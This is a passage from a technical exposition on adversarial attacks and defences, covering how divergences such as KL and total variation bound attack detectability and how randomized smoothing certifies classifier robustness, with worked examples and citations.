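Simulation is usually accurate enough for an attack budget. The average of $\max\{0,1-p_1(x)/p_0(x)\}$ over samples $x$ from $P_0$ is an unbiased estimate of the total variation, and with 10,000 samples its standard error is at most 0.005. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, simulation becomes inefficient when the true value is tiny and the relative error matters, since total variation can be exponentially small in the dimension. A budget of 0.05 or 0.1 is large enough to avoid this problem.

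### Talagrand's inequality

A KL limit also restricts how far an attacker can move the data. The earlier bound of this kind needed a space of finite diameter, and a Gaussian has none. Talagrand's inequality, named after the mathematician Michel Talagrand, removes the need for it. If the reference is $P=N(m,\sigma^2I)$, with equal and independent noise in every coordinate, then every distribution $Q$ satisfies

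$$W_2^2(Q,P)\le2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

When $Q$ is Gaussian, the two closed formulas prove the inequality, though it also holds for other $Q$. The mean shift contributes $\|m_Q-m\|^2$ to both sides. Along each principal axis of $Q$, let $t$ be the ratio of its standard deviation to $\sigma$. This axis adds $\sigma^2(t-1)^2$ to the left side and $\sigma^2(t^2-1-2\ln t)$ to the right. Cancelling the common terms reduces the claim to $\ln t\le t-1$, which holds for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$. Among Gaussians, the two sides are therefore equal exactly when the attack only shifts the mean. The first two rows of the table confirm this, since $2\times1\times0.125$ and $2\times0.01\times12.5$ both equal $0.25=0.5^2$.

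The order of the divergence also matters here. With $N(0,1)$ as the clean distribution and $N(0,4)$ as the attacked one, the inequality is $1\le1.61$. Putting the clean distribution first would give $1\le0.64$, which is false. So a KL budget of $\kappa$ with the attacked distribution first caps the Wasserstein distance at $\sigma\sqrt{2\kappa}$, but a budget in the other order gives no such cap.

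A Wasserstein limit still does not cap KL divergence: a shift of 0.5 costs $0.125/\sigma^2$, which grows without bound as the noise disappears.

### Small changes and the Fisher information

For distributions that have no closed formula, there is still a good approximation to KL divergence when the change is small. Let $p_\theta$ be a family of densities with parameters $\theta$, and let the attack move the parameters to $\theta+\delta$. Under the usual smoothness conditions,

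$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top I(\theta)\,\delta,\qquad I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla\ln p_\theta\,(\nabla\ln p_\theta)^\top\big].$$

The matrix $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which is large in directions where a small change in parameters makes a big difference to the likelihood of the data. The approximation comes from expanding $\ln p_{\theta+\delta}$ in powers of $\delta$ and averaging under $p_\theta$. The first-order term averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one, and the second-order term gives the quadratic form. Swapping the two distributions changes only the higher-order terms, so KL divergence is nearly symmetric when $\delta$ is small.

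For the mean of a Gaussian with fixed covariance, $I=S^{-1}$ and the approximation is exact: it is $D^2/2$ again. For a one-dimensional Gaussian in which the mean moves by $a$ and the standard deviation by $b$, the approximate KL divergence and the exact squared Wasserstein distance are

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{a^2+2b^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad W_2^2=a^2+b^2.$$

Again, only one of the two expressions contains the noise variance, as a divisor. When the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1, the approximate KL divergence is 0.010, and the exact value is 0.0085 or 0.0097, depending on the order of the two distributions. When it doubles to 2, the approximation gives 1, but the exact values are 0.318 and 0.807, so the approximation is no longer accurate.

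Where the approximation holds, it gives the best small attack. If the attacker's gain is roughly linear in the parameters, with gradient $g$, and the KL budget is $\kappa$, the largest gain is $\sqrt{2\kappa\,g^\top I^{-1}g}$. The attacker achieves it by moving the parameters along $I^{-1}g$ rather than along $g$. This direction is less steep, but it puts more of the change into the parameters that are hardest to estimate from the data.

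## Proofs about how well an attack can be detected

In the earlier sensor example, shifting the mean reading by half a standard deviation gave a total variation of 0.197 and a KL divergence of 0.125. Both limit how well a defender can tell attacked readings from clean ones. Total variation gives the exact limit, while KL divergence gives a looser one that is much easier to calculate over many readings.

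### Total variation and the errors of a test

Let $P$ be the distribution of clean data and $Q$ the distribution of attacked data. A detector receives an observation $x$ and raises an alarm if $x$ falls in some set $A$. It raises a false alarm with probability $P(A)$ and misses an attack with probability $1-Q(A)$. The two errors add up to

$$P(A)+1-Q(A)=1-\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big).$$

By definition, the difference in brackets cannot exceed the total variation, so for every detector the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least $1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. A detector that raises the alarm exactly where $q(x)>p(x)$ attains this minimum. A randomized detector cannot do better. If it raises the alarm with probability $\phi(x)$, the bracket becomes $\int\phi\,(q-p)$, which is largest when $\phi$ is 1 wherever $q$ exceeds $p$ and 0 elsewhere. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown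 Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that $1-\mathrm{TV}$ is also the overlapping area under the two density curves.

If half of the observations come from an attack, the error rate is half of this sum, so the best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. For the shift of half a standard deviation, this is 59.9%, not much better than the 50% from random guessing.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. If only 1% of readings are attacked, the most accurate detector for the half-deviation shift raises the alarm only for readings more than 9.4 standard deviations above the clean mean. In practice it never raises the alarm, yet it is right 99% of the time. Operators more often fix a tolerable false-alarm rate and minimize misses. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best detector for that purpose raises the alarm when $q(x)/p(x)$ exceeds a threshold. No detector's catch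 rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than the total variation. With 5% false alarms, the catch rate for the same shift therefore cannot exceed 24.7%, and the best detector catches 12.6% of attacked readings.

These limits apply to any detector whose only input is $x$, whether a formula, a neural network or a human observer. Building the best detector requires knowing both $P$ and $Q$ exactly, so most real detectors do worse. A defender with a second sensor that the attacker cannot reach may do better, but the limits then depend on the joint distributions of both sensors' readings.

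### Bounds from KL divergence

Two inequalities turn KL divergence into a limit on detection.

Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, has a short proof. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities of an event under the two distributions. Processing cannot increase KL divergence, so the full divergence is at least the divergence between "the event happened" and "it did not":

$$\mathrm{KL}\ \ge\ a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\ \ge\ 2(a-b)^2.$$

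The second step subtracts the right side from the middle expression and differentiates with respect to $b$, which gives $(b-a)\big(\tfrac{1}{b(1-b)}-4\big)$. Since $b(1-b)$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{4}$, the difference is smallest at $b=a$, where it is zero. Choosing the event with the largest $|a-b|$ then gives the inequality. *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that the constant is the best possible.

Pinsker's bound reaches 1 when the KL divergence is 2, and from there on it excludes nothing. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) traces to papers of 1978 and 1979, never becomes empty:

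$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality follows from the previous section's result that total variation is at most $\sqrt{1-B^2}$, where $B=\int\sqrt{pq}$ is the overlap. Since $B$ is the average of $\exp(-\tfrac12\ln(p/q))$ under $P$, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, $B\ge e^{-\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Total variation is therefore at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$. The previous section's bound of $1-\tfrac12e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ is a slightly weaker form of the same result, and *Fano's inequality for random variables* improves its factor of one half to $e^{-1/e}\approx0.69$. Bretagnolle-Huber becomes tighter than Pinsker at a KL divergence of about 1.6, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024).

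Because total variation is symmetric, both inequalities hold with either distribution first in the KL divergence, so a defender or attacker can use whichever divergence is smaller. When an attack raises a standard deviation from 1 to 2, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.40 with the clean distribution first and 0.64 with the attacked one first. The true total variation is 0.323.

### Stein's lemma

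Suppose the defender collects $n$ independent observations and keeps the false-alarm rate below a fixed $\epsilon$. Stein's lemma gives the rate at which the smallest possible probability of a miss then falls:

$$\ln(\text{miss probability})=-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+o(n),$$

where $o(n)$ stands for terms that grow more slowly than $n$. The clean distribution comes first here. On clean data, the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over the observations settles near $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$. A detector with few false alarms has to stay silent on most sequences of this kind. Under attack, each such sequence is less likely by a factor of about $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$, so that is roughly the probability that an attack produces one of them and escapes.

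If the defender instead fixes the miss rate and minimizes false alarms, the false-alarm rate falls exponentially with exponent $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ per observation. For the attack that doubles the standard deviation, each further observation eventually cuts the miss rate by about 27% when the false-alarm rate is fixed, and the false-alarm rate by about 55% when the miss rate is fixed.

The lemma is exact for the earlier example, in which a clean reading is always 0 and an attack turns 1% of the readings into 1. The defender raises the alarm at the first 1, which never causes a false alarm, and misses the attack with probability $0.99^n$. The KL divergence with the clean distribution first is $-\ln0.99$, so the miss probability equals $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}$. It is 37% after 100 readings and falls to 1% after about 460.

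Usually the lemma is far less accurate at realistic sample sizes. *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (Lungu and Kontoyiannis, 2024) compares two sources of zeros and ones, which produce a one with probability 0.6 and 0.25 respectively. If the first is the clean source, Stein's lemma gives an estimated miss rate of about one in a million after 50 observations. The true rate is 0.1% when the false-alarm limit is 1.6%, and 9.8% when the limit is 0.006%, so the estimate is roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times too small.

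The leading term of the lemma does not depend on $\epsilon$, the limit on false alarms. Volker Strassen's refinement adds $-\sqrt n\,\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)-\tfrac12\ln n$ to the logarithm, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\ln(p/q)$ on clean data. This also fails when the limit is strict. At 0.006% it gives a value of 84 for a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Lungu and Kontoyiannis derive another approximation for limits that shrink exponentially with $n$, and it gives 0.083, compared with the true value of 0.098.

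### Accumulation over repeated samples

For the half-deviation shift, the clean and attacked distributions of the average of $n$ independent readings lie $0.5\sqrt n$ standard deviations apart.

| Readings | Total KL | Best accuracy | Pinsker's limit on accuracy | Bretagnolle-Huber limit | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 59.9% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 75% | 81.4% | 26% |
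| 16 | 2 | 84.1% | none | 96.5% | 64% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 99.4% | none | 99.9999% | 99.96% |

A perturbation budget that limits detection from one sample is therefore too large for a campaign of many samples. To hold the best possible detector to 60% accuracy over 100 readings, the attacker has to reduce the shift in each reading from 0.5 to 0.05 standard deviations. In general, the shift has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ readings.

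Many papers on control systems nevertheless limit the average divergence per step. In *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems*, Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2018) study a system's residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values. They require the KL divergence of the whole attacked residual sequence from the clean one, divided by the number of steps, to stay below $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.125$, the limit on the total divergence of a 100-step attack is 12.5, as in the last row of the table. They treat $\epsilon$ and the number of steps as tuning parameters and advise starting with small values of both. An advantage of the constraint is that it does not depend on which detector the defender uses.

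The table assumes that the defender knows the direction of the shift. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide whether to shift each reading up or down by half a standard deviation, the mean stays unchanged. The KL divergence per reading, with the attacked distribution first, drops from 0.125 to about 0.014, so the defender needs about nine times as many readings to reach the same total divergence.

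### KL divergence over short horizons

Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025) question their own measure of stealth in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*. Their attacker adds a bias to the random disturbances acting on a vehicle, and the defender watches those disturbances. Since the best detector's exact error rates are generally hard to calculate, they measure stealth by KL divergence, with the attacked distribution as the first argument. They justify this choice with the Pinsker and Bretagnolle-Huber inequalities and with Stein's lemma. But they note that, given the finite-sample corrections to Stein's lemma, KL divergence "may not be an appropriate measure of stealthiness" over a finite horizon. They leave finding a replacement to future work.

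Patil and colleagues also state Stein's lemma with the attacked distribution as the first argument of the divergence, but when the false-alarm rate is fixed, the attack-free distribution should come first. The two orders give the same value for a bias chosen in advance, but can give different values when the bias responds to the vehicle's state.

Even when two attacks have the same KL divergence per reading, which one is easier to detect can depend on the number of readings. For example, a sensor might show a spike in 1% of its clean readings, and an attack might remove the spikes. With the attacked distribution as the first argument, the KL divergence is 0.010 per reading, the same as for a mean shift of 0.142 standard deviations in Gaussian noise. After one reading, the shift is easier to detect, with a total variation of 0.057 compared with 0.010 for the missing spikes. After 100 readings,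 the missing spikes are easier to detect, with a total variation of 0.63 compared with 0.52 for the shift.

The objection does not affect the guarantee for small totals. If the KL divergence of the whole sequence is 0.01, Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to about 0.07, however long the sequence is. The objection matters when someone uses KL divergence to rank attacks, or to predict error rates once the total is near 1 or above. Total variation over the whole sequence is the exact measure, but it is often too hard to compute. For a defender who wants both kinds of error to be equally small, the squared Hellinger distance, $1-B$, is a better guide than KL divergence. Lungu and Kontoyiannis cite the result that the number of samples needed to bring both errors below $\epsilon$ is, up to constant factors, $\ln(1/\epsilon)/(1-B)$. For a small mean shift, $1-B$ is about a quarter of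 the KL divergence, so the two errors fall together much more slowly than misses alone do under Stein's lemma.

### Why a small Wasserstein distance does not hide an attack

As the previous section showed, a Wasserstein limit does not cap KL divergence, because even a small shift is easy to detect when the noise is small enough. An appendix by Patil and colleagues gives another example. The clean signal is Brownian motion, a continuous random path, and the attack multiplies the whole path by 1.1. Every point moves by a tenth of its value, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of paths is small, and it stays small however often the defender measures. But each measured step of the path gives the defender another independent estimate of the noise level. The defender's best possible accuracy is about 75% with 100 measurements, 88% with 300 and 98% with 1,000. A defender who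 could watch the path continuously would identify the attack with certainty. Patil and colleagues therefore allow their attacker to add a bias but not to rescale the noise.

A limit on the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ restricts detectors that respond gradually. If a detector's score changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the data, an attack can change the average score by at most $L\,W_1$. The best detectors switch on an alarm at a threshold, so they have no finite $L$ and this bound doesn't apply to them.

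### Detectors that researchers have built

A defender who knows a sensor's noise distribution can build the best detector directly from it. Nobody knows the distribution of natural images or software, so detectors of adversarial examples in these domains rely on samples and on features chosen by their designers.

In an early attempt, *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) compared a batch of suspect inputs with a batch of legitimate ones. Their statistic was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between the two batches in the average value of any function from a class of smooth functions. They resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large the statistic would be if both batches came from the same source, and flagged the suspect batch when the p-value fell below 0.05. Clean batches passed about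 95% of the time. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if the test flagged it in all 200 trials.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the test detected a one-step gradient attack with an L-infinity size of 0.275 from 50 adversarial inputs. It needed 100 to detect an attack that changed about 16 pixels per image. It failed to detect an attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average, even with 500 inputs.

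Success of this kind gives a lower bound on total variation. If the total variation for single inputs is $t$, the total variation for batches of $n$ independent inputs is at most $1-(1-t)^n$. A test that almost always catches batches of 50 with 5% false alarms therefore implies that $t$ is at least about 0.06. The failure at 500 gives no upper bound, because another test might have succeeded.

A better test clearly exists for one of the experiments by Grosse and colleagues. The features in their Android malware dataset are all 0 or 1, but the gradient attack produced values in between. As they point out, a simple check for such values would catch the attack from a single input, while their general-purpose test needed 50.

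The batch test also cannot identify which inputs are adversarial, and an attacker can make detection harder by mixing adversarial inputs with clean ones. Hiding one adversarial input among every 99 clean ones divides the total variation per input by 100. To detect individual adversarial inputs, Grosse and colleagues trained the classifier with an extra output for adversarial examples, which caught more than 80% of them on two of three datasets. They noted in a footnote that later work had shown this approach to be vulnerable to optimization-based attacks.

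Later studies found that the MMD test missed adversarial images, which raised the question of whether their distribution differs from that of natural images. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the failures came from the test itself. They replaced its fixed Gaussian comparison function with one based on a neural network, tuned the test for its power to detect differences, and corrected for dependence between adversarial inputs. With these changes, the test detected the attacks. A bound on the best possible test does not show how close a given detector comes to it, so a detector's failure is not evidence that an attack is statistically well hidden. *USAD* (2026), short for uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection, continues this line of work.

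*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025), by contrast, examines one input at a time. It passes an image through a neural network to get a list of positive features that add up to one, then compares the list with a prototype for each class in two ways. The first uses the KL divergence from prototype to image, which responds to small changes in many features. The second counts the features that differ by more than a set fraction of the average difference, and responds to large changes in a few. If the two comparisons choose different classes, the detector raises an alarm. The inequalities above do not apply to this KL divergence because it compares one image's features with a class prototype, rather than clean data with attacked data.

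Li and Shoukry prove that no attack can make both comparisons choose the attacker's class if four conditions hold. Both comparisons must be right on the clean image, the change in the features must have limited length, no feature may change by more than 3/16 of its value, and the prototypes of the true class and the attacker's class must be far enough apart in at least one feature.

They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks of L-infinity size 2/255. Of 5,000 test images, 3,345 met the conditions of the theorem, and the detector handled all of these correctly under attack. It succeeded on 42% of the other 1,655, for an overall recall of 81%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, only 510 of 5,000 images met the conditions.

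The recall of 0.97 and precision of 0.96 in the abstract are for an extended version, KoALA+, which adds identifying features for each class and a third comparison. These scores also count an attacked image as a success if the detector raises no alarm but classifies it correctly. Across three attacks, Li and Shoukry found that the basic version flagged 64% to 66% of attacked images and KoALA+ flagged 69% to 74%. In the same comparison, an older detector, Feature Squeezing, flagged 100% of the PGD examples but only 5% of those from a one-step gradient attack. Nobody has calculated the total variation between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, so it is unknown how much any of these detectors could be improved.

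## Proofs about how much robustness is possible

The limits on detection apply to any rule whose only input is the data, including a classifier. If no test can reliably tell noisy copies of a clean image from noisy copies of an attacked one, no classifier can treat the two sets of copies very differently. A defender can therefore add noise and use the bound on detection to prove robustness.

### Randomized smoothing

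Let $f$ be any classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, asks $f$ for a label each time and returns the most common one:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The noise turns a clean image and its attacked version into two overlapping Gaussians with the same covariance. If the attack adds a change $\delta$ of Euclidean length $r$, the earlier formulas give

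$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \mathrm{TV}=2\Phi\Big(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\Big)-1.$$

Doubling the noise cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. Processing cannot increase an f-divergence, so these values also limit how far the distribution of labels can move for any network $f$.

Pinot and colleagues apply the total variation bound to a classifier that labels a single noisy copy of the image, without a vote. An attack of length $r$ can lower this classifier's accuracy by at most $2\Phi(r/2\sigma)-1$. On CIFAR-10 they report over 82% accuracy on clean images and a guaranteed 45% against attacks of length 0.5. A vote can give a stronger guarantee for an individual image, because an attack can change some votes without changing the winner.

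### Three certificates from the same votes

Suppose noisy copies of $x$ receive label $A$ with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $B$ with probability $p_B$. Let $P$ be the distribution of labels around the clean input and $Q$ the distribution around the attacked one. The attack succeeds only if another class becomes at least as likely as $A$ under $Q$, and this takes the smallest change from $P$ when that class is $B$. The minimum divergence between $P$ and $Q$ at which $B$ ties with $A$ therefore gives a certificate: no attack can succeed if its perturbation is small enough that the noise keeps the divergence below this minimum. The certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which this holds.

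Total variation gives the shortest derivation. If it equals $t$, then $A$ loses at most $t$ and $B$ gains at most $t$. The winner is therefore safe as long as $t<(p_A-p_B)/2$, which holds for every change shorter than

$$r_{\mathrm{TV}}=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac12+\frac{p_A-p_B}{4}\Big).$$

For KL divergence, let $Z=1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2$. Let $R$ be the distribution that gives $\sqrt{p_Ap_B}/Z$ to each of $A$ and $B$, and $p_i/Z$ to every other class. Substituting $R$ into the definition gives, for every $Q$,

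$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)+\tfrac12(q_B-q_A)\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}-\ln Z.$$

If $B$ has caught up, the first two terms on the right are at least zero. The attack therefore needs a divergence of at least $-\ln Z$, and the winner is safe for every change shorter than

$$r_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\big(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\big)}.$$

The third certificate uses the exact shape of the noise. It comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Among all regions that contain a share $p_A$ of the clean copies, they ask which one loses the most when the Gaussian shifts by $\delta$. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, it is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. The share of $A$ can therefore fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. By the same argument, the share of $B$ can rise no higher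 than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. These two values meet at

$$r_{\mathrm{NP}}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The table gives the three radii for $\sigma=0.5$.

| $p_A$, $p_B$ | Total variation | KL | Neyman-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.127 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.524 | 0.505 | 0.641 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.659 | 0.898 | 1.163 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.673 | 1.175 | 1.545 |

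Total variation is nearly exact for close votes, but it cannot certify a radius above $1.35\sigma$, even when the vote is unanimous. KL divergence has no such limit if the attacked distribution comes first. If the clean distribution comes first, the 90-to-10 vote certifies a radius of only 0.43, and no vote certifies more than $1.18\sigma$. The divergence between the two noise distributions is the same in either order, so a defender can use whichever order gives the larger radius.

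*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) compares these and several other divergences. Its printed radius for total variation contains $(p_A-p_B)/2$, but the paper's own inequality gives $(p_A-p_B)/4$. The printed version would certify a radius of 1.28 for the 90-to-10 vote, twice what Cohen and colleagues prove possible. The KL formula is for noise of variance $\sigma^2/2$, while the others assume $\sigma^2$. This difference affects the paper's ranking, which puts the chi-squared divergence strictly ahead of KL divergence. With the same noise and two classes, both give a radius of $\sigma\sqrt{-\ln(4p_Ap_B)}$.

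Cohen and colleagues also prove that their radius is tight. For any perturbation longer than the radius, there is a base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ whose smoothed version predicts a different class, so certifying a larger radius requires more information about $f$. A particular network may well be more robust than its certificate guarantees, but for a linear classifier with two classes, the radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

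Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Hayes uses 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepts a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. Even if all the copies get the same label, this proves only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$.

Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given length. It was 49% at a Euclidean length of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. They chose the noise level separately for each length. A length of 3 needed $\sigma=1$, which reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%, compared with 67% at $\sigma=0.25$. A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000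 pixel values by 8 grey levels each out of 255.

### Recovering the exact radius from divergences

The KL certificate is shorter than the exact one because it must also hold for distributions that the attacker cannot produce. In the 90-to-10 example, a change of length 0.55 has a KL divergence of 0.605, and some distributions with a divergence of only 0.511 would overturn the vote. But the attacker can only shift the Gaussian, and a shift of 0.55 leaves $A$ with at least 57% of the votes. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach as enlarging the set of shifted distributions to a ball of all distributions close to the original.

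Using a different single divergence helps little. The Rényi divergences are a family indexed by a number $\alpha$, with KL divergence as the limit at $\alpha=1$. Choosing the best $\alpha$ only raises the radius in the example from 0.505 to 0.516.

Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, use several divergences together. The defender calculates a limit on each, then solves a small convex problem whose unknowns are the attacked shares of $A$, of $B$ and of all other classes. If $A$ stays ahead at every point that satisfies all the limits, the prediction is safe. The exact answer comes from the hockey-stick divergences, which weight one of the distributions by a number $\beta\ge0$:

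$$H_\beta(Q\,\|\,P)=\max_E\,\big[Q(E)-\beta P(E)\big].$$

At $\beta=1$ this is total variation. (As an f-divergence, it also has a constant subtracted when $\beta<1$.) For Gaussian noise and a shift of $s=r/\sigma$ standard deviations,

$$H_\beta=\Phi\Big(\frac s2-\frac{\ln\beta}{s}\Big)-\beta\,\Phi\Big(-\frac s2-\frac{\ln\beta}{s}\Big).$$

Each $\beta$ limits the attacked share of $B$ to $\beta p_B+H_\beta$. At the exact radius of 0.641, total variation is 0.478, so the total variation bound alone would allow $B$ to rise from 10% to 58% of the votes. With $\beta=2.27$, the limit is $0.227+0.273=0.5$, exactly a tie. In general, the value of $\beta$ that makes the last $\Phi$ equal to $p_B$ gives the same bound as the half-space argument. Total variation measures the largest change in the probability of any event, and the event that changes most usually doesn't have a clean probability of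 10%. Choosing $\beta$ adjusts the divergence to events whose clean probability is $p_B$.

With more than two classes, two hockey-stick divergences are enough, but which two depends on $p_A$ and $p_B$. Yang and colleagues note that hockey-stick divergences are harder to estimate for general noise than KL and Rényi divergences. KL and Rényi divergences also add over independent coordinates, so they are convenient when the noise has many parts.

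### The barrier for L-infinity budgets

A Euclidean radius gives a weak L-infinity guarantee when an image has many pixels. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. A change of Euclidean length 1, spread evenly over all these values, alters each by only two thirds of a grey level, while L-infinity experiments commonly allow changes of up to 8 grey levels.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that smoothing requires large noise whatever the noise distribution. Suppose smoothing with some distribution protects every base classifier against all changes of size $\epsilon$ in an Lp norm whenever the winning class leads by more than $\gamma$. Then shifting the noise by any such change alters its distribution by at most $\gamma$ in total variation. Otherwise, the shift would change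 some event's probability by more than $\gamma$, and one could build a base classifier around that event whose vote the attack overturns.

To hide a shift, the noise has to be wide in the direction of the shift. An L-infinity budget allows shifts of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$. Blum and colleagues find at least $d/2$ mutually perpendicular changes of this length. The noise must be wide along each of them, and Pythagoras' theorem adds up the requirements. For $p\ge2$ the result is

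$$\mathbb{E}\|\eta\|_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon^2 d^{\,2-2/p}}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2}.$$

For L-infinity, the average variance per coordinate therefore has to grow in proportion to $d$. For $p=2$ it need not grow at all.

With a budget of 8 grey levels and $\gamma=0.5$, the bound requires noise with a root-mean-square size of 22 grey levels per value on CIFAR-10 and 155 on ImageNet. For comparison, values drawn uniformly from the full range of 0 to 255 have a standard deviation of 74. Gaussian smoothing needs 657 grey levels on CIFAR-10 for a vote of 75 to 25, about thirty times the bound. Both amounts grow at the same rate with $d$, so Blum and colleagues call Gaussian smoothing almost optimal for this purpose. For small images, the theorem does not rule out a better noise distribution.

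A classifier can still be useful under large noise because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. If an image is enlarged from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224, averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of four. The noise required by the theorem rises by the same factor, so storing the same picture at a higher resolution need not make L-infinity certification harder. The barrier concerns guarantees that hold for every base classifier, so it does not apply to methods that use the weights of a particular network.

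### Certificates for Wasserstein budgets

Gaussian noise on pixel values is poorly suited to an attacker who moves brightness between pixels. When Wong and colleagues introduced the Wasserstein budget for images, they tried to extend existing certificates that use duality to bound a network's outputs over a convex set of inputs. The Wasserstein ball fits this framework, but they report a "fundamental roadblock" to obtaining nontrivial bounds.

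Bounds can become loose when a method stores a separate range for each pixel. Suppose an image of 28 by 28 pixels is uniformly dark, and an attacker may move 10% of its total brightness by one pixel, or a smaller amount farther. The attacker can make a chosen pixel about thirty times as bright by taking brightness from the pixels around it, but cannot do this to all pixels at once. Separate ranges don't capture that restriction, so the method has to allow for a far stronger attacker.

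*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids the problem by adding noise to flows between neighbouring pixels. If the transport cost is the number of horizontal and vertical steps, any transport plan breaks down into flows between adjacent pixels. The Wasserstein distance between two images is then the smallest total absolute flow that turns one into the other. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 1,512 adjacent pairs, so the attacker's change becomes a vector of 1,512 flows with a limited L1 norm.

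Laplace noise, with density proportional to $e^{-|u|/b}$, suits an L1 budget. If the attack's flows add up to $\rho$, the density of the noisy flows changes nowhere by more than a factor of $e^{\rho/b}$. The share of $A$ can fall by at most this factor and the share of $B$ can rise by at most the same factor, so the vote is safe for

$$\rho<\frac b2\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

With $b=0.01$ and a vote of 90 to 10, the certified budget is 0.011, enough to move 1.1% of the brightness by one pixel. According to Hayes, the tight formula for Laplace noise is $-b\ln(1-p_A+p_B)$, which raises the budget to 0.016.

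A Wasserstein budget can also apply to the whole dataset. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, bound the average accuracy of a randomized classifier when the data distribution moves by at most $\epsilon$ in $W_1$. For Gaussian noise, pair each clean example with its shifted version, and let $r$ be the distance between them. The classifier's expected accuracy on the pair differs by at most $\psi(r)=2\Phi(r/2\sigma)-1$. Since $\psi$ is concave, its average over all pairs is at most $\psi$ of the average distance:

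$$|\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}|\le\mathbb{E}\,\psi(r)\le\psi(\epsilon).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, accuracy falls by at most 8 percentage points. An attacker who uses the whole budget to move 1% of the examples by 10 can lower accuracy by at most one point. The bound is largest when every example moves by the same amount. The result covers natural shifts as well as attacks, but it cannot be used to identify which predictions are safe.

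### Noise in the model's weights

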